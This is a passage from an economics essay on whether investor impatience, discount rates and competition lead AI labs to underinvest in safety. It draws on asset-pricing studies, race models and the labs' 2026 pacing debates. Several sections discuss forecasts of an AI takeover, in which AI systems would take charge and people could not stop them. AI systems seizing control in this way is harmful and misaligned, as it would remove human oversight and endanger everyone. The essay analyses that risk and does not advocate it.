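A highly valued company has to keep growing quickly to justify its price. To justify a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would have to increase its revenue by roughly 70% to 80% a year from its present level until 2030. Rolfes thought even the slightly slower growth needed in June had no precedent for a software company of that size. In his middle scenario, Anthropic is very successful and reaches $250 billion to $350 billion of revenue by 2030, but is still worth less than $965 billion.

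Michael Jensen, who in the 1980s had dismissed most worries about short-termism, argued in 2005 that an excessive share price can itself be dangerous, because managers who can't earn enough to justify it may start taking reckless bets or falsifying their accounts to keep it up. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, which Morningstar published before the company listed, Rolfes advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow its releases or limit what it could earn from its best models. He presented rogue AI as an operational risk that could cost the company money through lawsuits, regulation and lost trust, so he wasn't telling investors to oppose safeguards, but those who follow his advice will be watching for delays that safeguards cause.

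The return investors require also determines how much a delay costs them. If safety work pushed back all of Anthropic's future profits by three months, investors who require 12% a year would lose almost 3% of the company's value, or about $42 billion. Investors who required only 3% would lose less than 1%. Investors can therefore be fully confident of profits in the 2040s and still find a pause very expensive, even before considering what rivals would do in the meantime.

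Patient investors can even make managers more short-sighted. In Stein's model, the less investors discount later years, the more an extra dollar of earnings today raises the share price. Managers in the model who sell a tenth of their shares each year demand an 83% return from hidden investments when investors require 10%, and 133% when investors require only 5%.

### What interest rates suggest about AI

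Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that share prices are a poor guide to what investors expect from AI. AI companies might not keep the profits, because governments could seize them. Faster growth also raises interest rates, which lowers the value of future profits, so it isn't clear that share prices would rise. They also objected that the winning lab might not be listed, but this carries less weight now that anyone can buy shares in Anthropic.

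Chow and colleagues prefer to look at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. They define transformative AI as technology that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or kills everyone. If people expected to be much richer soon, they would see less point in saving. They would also save less if they expected to be dead. Lenders would then have to offer higher rates to attract savings:

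real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + a × growth rate

Here *a* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Using inflation-linked bonds and economists' forecasts from many countries, Chow and colleagues found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point. Growth of 30% is far outside their data, but taken literally, the estimate implies that it would add around 15 points to real rates. At the end of 2022, the ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%.

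The evidence on the effect of danger comes from studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

*AGI and the EMH*, the forum post that grew into the paper, concluded that market prices decisively implied that transformative AI would not arrive within ten years. Either it was further off than many researchers thought, or markets were badly wrong. Anyone who believed markets were wrong could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety.

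Low real interest rates are also direct evidence that investors are patient. At 1.6% a year, a safe payment of $100 billion in 20 years is worth about $73 billion today, far more than it would be at the discount rates companies use.

### Newer studies

Other economists have since explained how investors could expect dramatic growth without much effect on interest rates. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, asked how much growth would justify what technology companies are spending on AI. They estimate about 7% a year in the long run, but with great uncertainty. Safe interest rates rise by only about half a percentage point, because nervous people save more, which offsets most of the effect of growth. In a model by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while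 the safe rate falls to nearly zero.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied bond yields around 30 dates when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term US government bond yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Falls this large were rare across thousands of sets of random dates.

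Andrews and Farboodi then used the forecasting site Metaculus to sort the releases. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, and was too small to distinguish from chance around the other 13. The shares of Nvidia and of large American companies as a whole showed no clear reaction to either group.

The direction is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory would suggest. To explain this in a simple model, the average release would have had to lower expected growth in people's spending by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 or 2.9 points, which is hard to believe. Less extreme explanations are that AI may be enriching people who save most of what they earn, or that ordinary bondholders may fear for their jobs, as in Maresca's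 model.

The result also depends on which models are included. All 30 dates involve companies that kept their main models closed. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the typical release of a model that anyone could download. When open and closed models were both included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. So bond investors seem to react to AI news, but it is unclear what they think it means.

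### Why markets are a poor guide to catastrophe

Expecting extinction lowers bond prices and raises interest rates, as does expecting limitless wealth, because people would have no use for money in either case. A rise in rates could therefore mean that investors had become more hopeful or more frightened. Fear of a disaster that most people would survive has the opposite effect, because people who expect hard times want safe savings, and their demand pushes rates down.

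Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones that pay out on the same date. Extinction or limitless wealth would make money, and therefore both bonds, worthless, so a change in the chance of either shouldn't affect the bonds' relative price. That price did change around the releases, so something else was also moving the market.

Nobody can collect on a share after human extinction, so share prices also depend on what happens if people survive. In Chen's model, the threat of extinction narrows the gap between the prices of AI shares and other shares, because the insurance that AI shares provide is worthless if nobody is alive to claim it. A trader who was certain of extinction in 2040 would gain little from a bet that paid out in 2041. At best they could bet on interest rates rising beforehand, which would pay off only if other investors came to share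 their view in time.

For these reasons, a $1.5 trillion valuation shows neither that investors have considered an AI catastrophe and found it unlikely nor that they have ignored it. They could put the chance at 10% and pay for the profits they would get in the other 90% of cases, and the price would look much the same as if they had simply been a little less optimistic about growth.

### Which versions of the claim survive

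Companies can follow financial incentives closely and still plan far ahead. The leaders of Amazon and Facebook often invested in projects that looked wasteful at the time because they expected them to pay off years later. Even young start-ups spend heavily on hiring and training, which costs them in the first year and helps over the next five. In these cases the company itself benefits. Companies tend to neglect work whose benefits spread widely and are hard to trace back to anyone, however far ahead they plan.

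AI investors have paid very high prices for companies with little profit, so the broad claim that they care only about the next few quarters is wrong. The milder claim that many of them are relying on a quick resale may well be true, but valuations can't confirm it.

The claims about managers hold up better. A chief executive or employee who plans to sell shares next spring has a reason to cut spending whose value buyers can't judge, even if every buyer intends to hold the shares for 30 years. High required returns also make delay costly for investors, even those fully confident of distant profits. Both pressures can reduce safety spending at a company worth over a trillion dollars, and high required returns would do so even if investors could see exactly what the money was buying.

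## If the danger is only a few years away

On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's foundation board, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would be in charge and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the American military.

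The short-termism argument assumes that the harm comes after investors have sold their shares and managers have left. Three years is less than half of an average chief executive's time in the job and less than a third of a venture fund's life, so most of the people who now own and run the labs would still be there. If Christiano is right, they have little reason to ignore the danger just because it is in the future. But a near date doesn't make delaying a product any cheaper, and it probably makes the race between labs worse.

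### Discounting over three years

The table shows today's value of a $100 billion harm at a typical government discount rate and at one close to the average company hurdle rate.

| Years until the harm | Value at 3% | Value at 15% | Weight lost by using 15% instead of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $97 billion | $87 billion | 10% |
| 3 | $92 billion | $66 billion | 28% |
| 10 | $74 billion | $25 billion | 67% |
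| 30 | $41 billion | $1.5 billion | 96% |

Suppose Anthropic's shareholders believe there is a 10% chance that an AI takeover in three years' time will wipe out their $1.5 trillion, and that a safety programme would cut the chance to 8%. The programme is worth $30 billion in three years, which is $27 billion today to patient shareholders who discount at 3% a year and $20 billion to impatient ones who discount at 15%. Both should approve it if it costs $15 billion. If the same danger were 30 years away, the patient shareholders would pay up to $12 billion and the impatient ones less than $0.5 billion.

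### The forecasts differ by more than the discount rates

A week after the lecture, Christiano said on a podcast that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if labs went ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the labs slowed down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put the risk of a takeover within three years near 50% if labs take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board.

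Other forecasts are lower or cover longer periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a forecasting group that gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. These figures describe different events, so they can't be compared directly.

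When the danger is this close, investors' beliefs about the risk matter more than their patience. A shareholder who puts the three-year risk at 5% instead of 50% will value the same proportional cut in risk 90% less. Discounting at 15% a year instead of 3% lowers the value by only 28% over three years. An investor who won't pay for safety work may therefore disagree with Christiano about the risk rather than be impatient.

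Disbelief in the danger is a weaker explanation for how the people running the labs behave. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be two years away, as Semafor reported. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Still, staff with tens of millions of dollars in shares have a reason to talk themselves out of such worries, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had done so or honestly disagreed.

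### Incentives that end sooner

A danger three years away is still distant for a manager whose bonus depends on this year's revenue. In Stein's model, managers raise this year's earnings by reducing next year's, so they spend too little on things investors can't see, even when the loss comes only a year later. A closer danger doesn't solve this problem unless investors can see what managers have cut.

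Staff who sell their shares early avoid the loss if a lawsuit or security failure later ruins the company, but an AI takeover would still harm them. Early share sales are therefore a good reason to expect staff to be careless about accidents that hurt one company, but only a weak reason to expect them to be careless about a takeover.

Most of the harm would still fall on outsiders, even if it came soon. A founder who knowingly accepts a 1% chance of dying to build the most important technology in history also exposes about eight billion other people to that chance, which amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives.

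### Why more competitors can mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence, while safety lowers the chance that the result is a catastrophe. When more firms enter the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the technology's arrival to leave them worse off.

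A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Four labs are racing for a prize worth $1 trillion. There is a 40% chance of a catastrophe, which would cost each lab's owners $500 billion whoever caused it. Each lab has a one-in-four chance of winning if things go well:

¼ × 60% × $1 trillion − 40% × $500 billion = −$50 billion

Every lab would rather that nobody built the technology. But if one lab drops out and the risk falls only to 35%, its owners can expect to lose $175 billion, because they still face the risk of catastrophe and can no longer win the prize, so they stay in. With only two labs and the same 40% risk, each would expect to gain $100 billion.

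This example involves no discounting, so more patient owners wouldn't behave differently. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it makes the outcome safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. The model also suggests that if one firm can make a believable commitment to go slowly, its rivals should slow down too. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may want common rules for selfish reasons, because these would relieve the pressure on them.

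### How much of the rush is impatience?

Gan's race model quantifies the different causes, using the same 18-month scenario as Gan's work on safety computing. Three racing labs each put half their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is again 75%. If the labs followed a common rule that maximised their combined value, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

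The model measures how much safer an extra month of delay must make the world before a lab accepts it:

required reduction in danger = N × r + contest

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. Danger is the monthly chance of catastrophe, added up over the whole period. The discount rate appears because a delay postpones profits, and it is multiplied by N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The contest term is the chance of winning that a lab gives up by arriving later.

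Gan assumes that labs discount at only 3% a year. The required reduction is then about 8.3% for each month of delay. The contest between labs accounts for 7.5 points of that, but nobody has measured the contest term. Gan sets it so that racing labs choose to spend half their computing power on research. The term therefore covers whatever the other causes leave unexplained, and a higher discount rate in the same formula makes it smaller.

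| Labs' yearly discount rate | Discounting | Danger that falls on other labs | Left for the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 15% | 1.25 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 31% | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

If labs discounted at 31%, the return venture capitalists say they require, impatience and the externality together would explain nearly all of the rush. The result also depends on the assumed risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the required reduction is only 1.7% a month, and labs that discount at 15% would rush at least as much without a contest.

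So discount rates still matter when the danger is near. A high rate only slightly reduces the weight given to a harm 18 months away, but it makes every month of lost profit more expensive, and a lab that counts only a third of the danger needs a much bigger benefit to make up for that loss. Nobody knows what rate the labs' leaders use. The 31% rate exaggerates investors' impatience, for the reasons given earlier, while 3% seems too low for companies that depend on risky private funding.

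Impatience can't explain why the labs haven't slowed down together, though. In Gan's main case, a common delay of at most 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, raising a lab's chance of surviving from 25% to 53%. Owners who discount at 31% would lose about a quarter of their company's value by waiting a year, but the better chance of survival would still leave them about 60% better off. If only one lab slowed right down, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%, because its rivals would slow down only slightly.

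Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, also find that both causes matter. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can more easily keep each other to a safe pace when they discount the future less or when the danger is greater. But in their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), even patient firms take too much risk. If each firm is slow to notice that the other has stopped, both may carry on until disaster strikes.

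### What the labs did in 2026

As their leaders came to expect danger soon, the labs held back some models and asked for common limits, but mostly kept developing AI. In April Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

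Some of the restrictions came from the government. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The decision to hold back Mythos is weak evidence of patience. Holding back a finished model costs money now, which a short-sighted company should dislike, but the risk in these cases was that customers would misuse the model within weeks. A manager who cared only about the next few months could have made the same choice. OpenAI's two-week training pause is also weak evidence, because it followed a break-in.

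On 28 July more than 1,200 lab employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Pachocki, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. They said "intense competitive pressure" would keep any company from slowing down alone, and didn't mention investors' horizons in that explanation.

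In his September essay on pacing, Amodei argued that slower progress could give safety research and testing another year or two. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Hassabis and Amodei had said in January that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too.

Lab leaders have an interest in blaming competition, since it makes their own haste look unavoidable. The New York politician Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits. The government has also resisted slowing down. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't.

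The companies did sign a voluntary agreement with the White House on 29 September, covering internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but it doesn't limit speed. Gan's model suggests audits would help less than one might hope. If every lab in the model raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, partly because the labs would respond by racing faster.

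By November the worry had shifted to unreleased models. Axios' report on staff fears at Anthropic and OpenAI also described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

Keeping models internal could even make the race harder to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break an agreement to go slowly.

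On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and go past each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capabilities and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success.

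Kaplan's objection resembles the problem with early measures in drug trials. A shared limit based on a bad measure would let labs keep racing on whatever it didn't cover. Still, two rivals were openly discussing how to limit themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they care only about the next quarter. The discussion doesn't show that they are patient either, because even very impatient owners can gain from a shared delay.

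### When there is no time for slow research

If a safety project needs ten years and only three remain, it is worth nothing, and even a perfectly patient funder should cancel it. A lab that moves money from theory to testing its next model may therefore be responding sensibly to a forecast that little time remains, though from outside this looks the same as short-termism. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance each year that the danger will arrive and make a project useless should discount its results as steeply as an impatient investor with a 25% discount rate.

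More money can make up for only some of the lost time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that giving safety research all of a lab's computing power, 20 times its usual share, would make learning only about 2.7 times as fast. At that rate, ten years of ordinary safety research would still take more than three and a half years.

Gan uses the model to ask whether a regulator could promise both a cap on the monthly danger and a limit on delay. In the main scenario, the final AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take 17.2 months with all the lab's computing power, at 2.9 months per halving. The limit on delay allows 30 months, so no rule could meet both limits if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

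The productivity figure comes from fitting the model to forecasters' judgements, so the true figure could be very different. Amodei thinks today's AI models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will work out a solution as they become more capable. If they can, research that would take people ten years might take them much less time.

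If the danger is only a few years away, labs may also hurry more, because the prize is closer too. At a 15% discount rate, a $1 trillion prize is worth about $15 billion today if it is 30 years away and $658 billion if it is three years away. Impatient investors who would have ignored the distant prize have a strong reason to pursue the near one.

The length of the final stretch also matters. When Gan shortens it from 18 months to nine and keeps competition equally intense, the labs put as much computing power as they can into capability research. A month of delay then does less good, because the labs already have very dangerous AI models during that month.

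### If the forecasts are wrong

If the danger is real but 30 years away, the ordinary short-termism argument applies in full. Labs that had dropped their slow research because of a three-year forecast would have lost years they could have spent on it.

People who take short forecasts seriously can still be short-termist about the chance that the danger comes later. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 40% chance that the danger comes within three years and a 60% chance that it comes in 20. A ten-year project that would prevent $100 billion of harm would finish too late to help if the danger comes within three years. If it comes in 20, the project is worth $55 billion today at a 3% discount rate and $6 billion at 15%. After accounting for the 60% chance of the later date, the project is worth $33 billion to a patient funder using the lower rate and less than $4 billion to an impatient one using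 the higher rate.

If there is no serious danger, extra safety spending and delays would mostly be a waste, though they would prevent some ordinary mistakes. Investors would have been right to resist them, whatever their time horizons.

Christiano's 50% applies only if labs take no proactive steps, so a quiet 2029 could mean that he was wrong, that the precautions worked, or that everyone was lucky. Managers looking for savings would be tempted to treat the warning as a false alarm and cut the safety budget.
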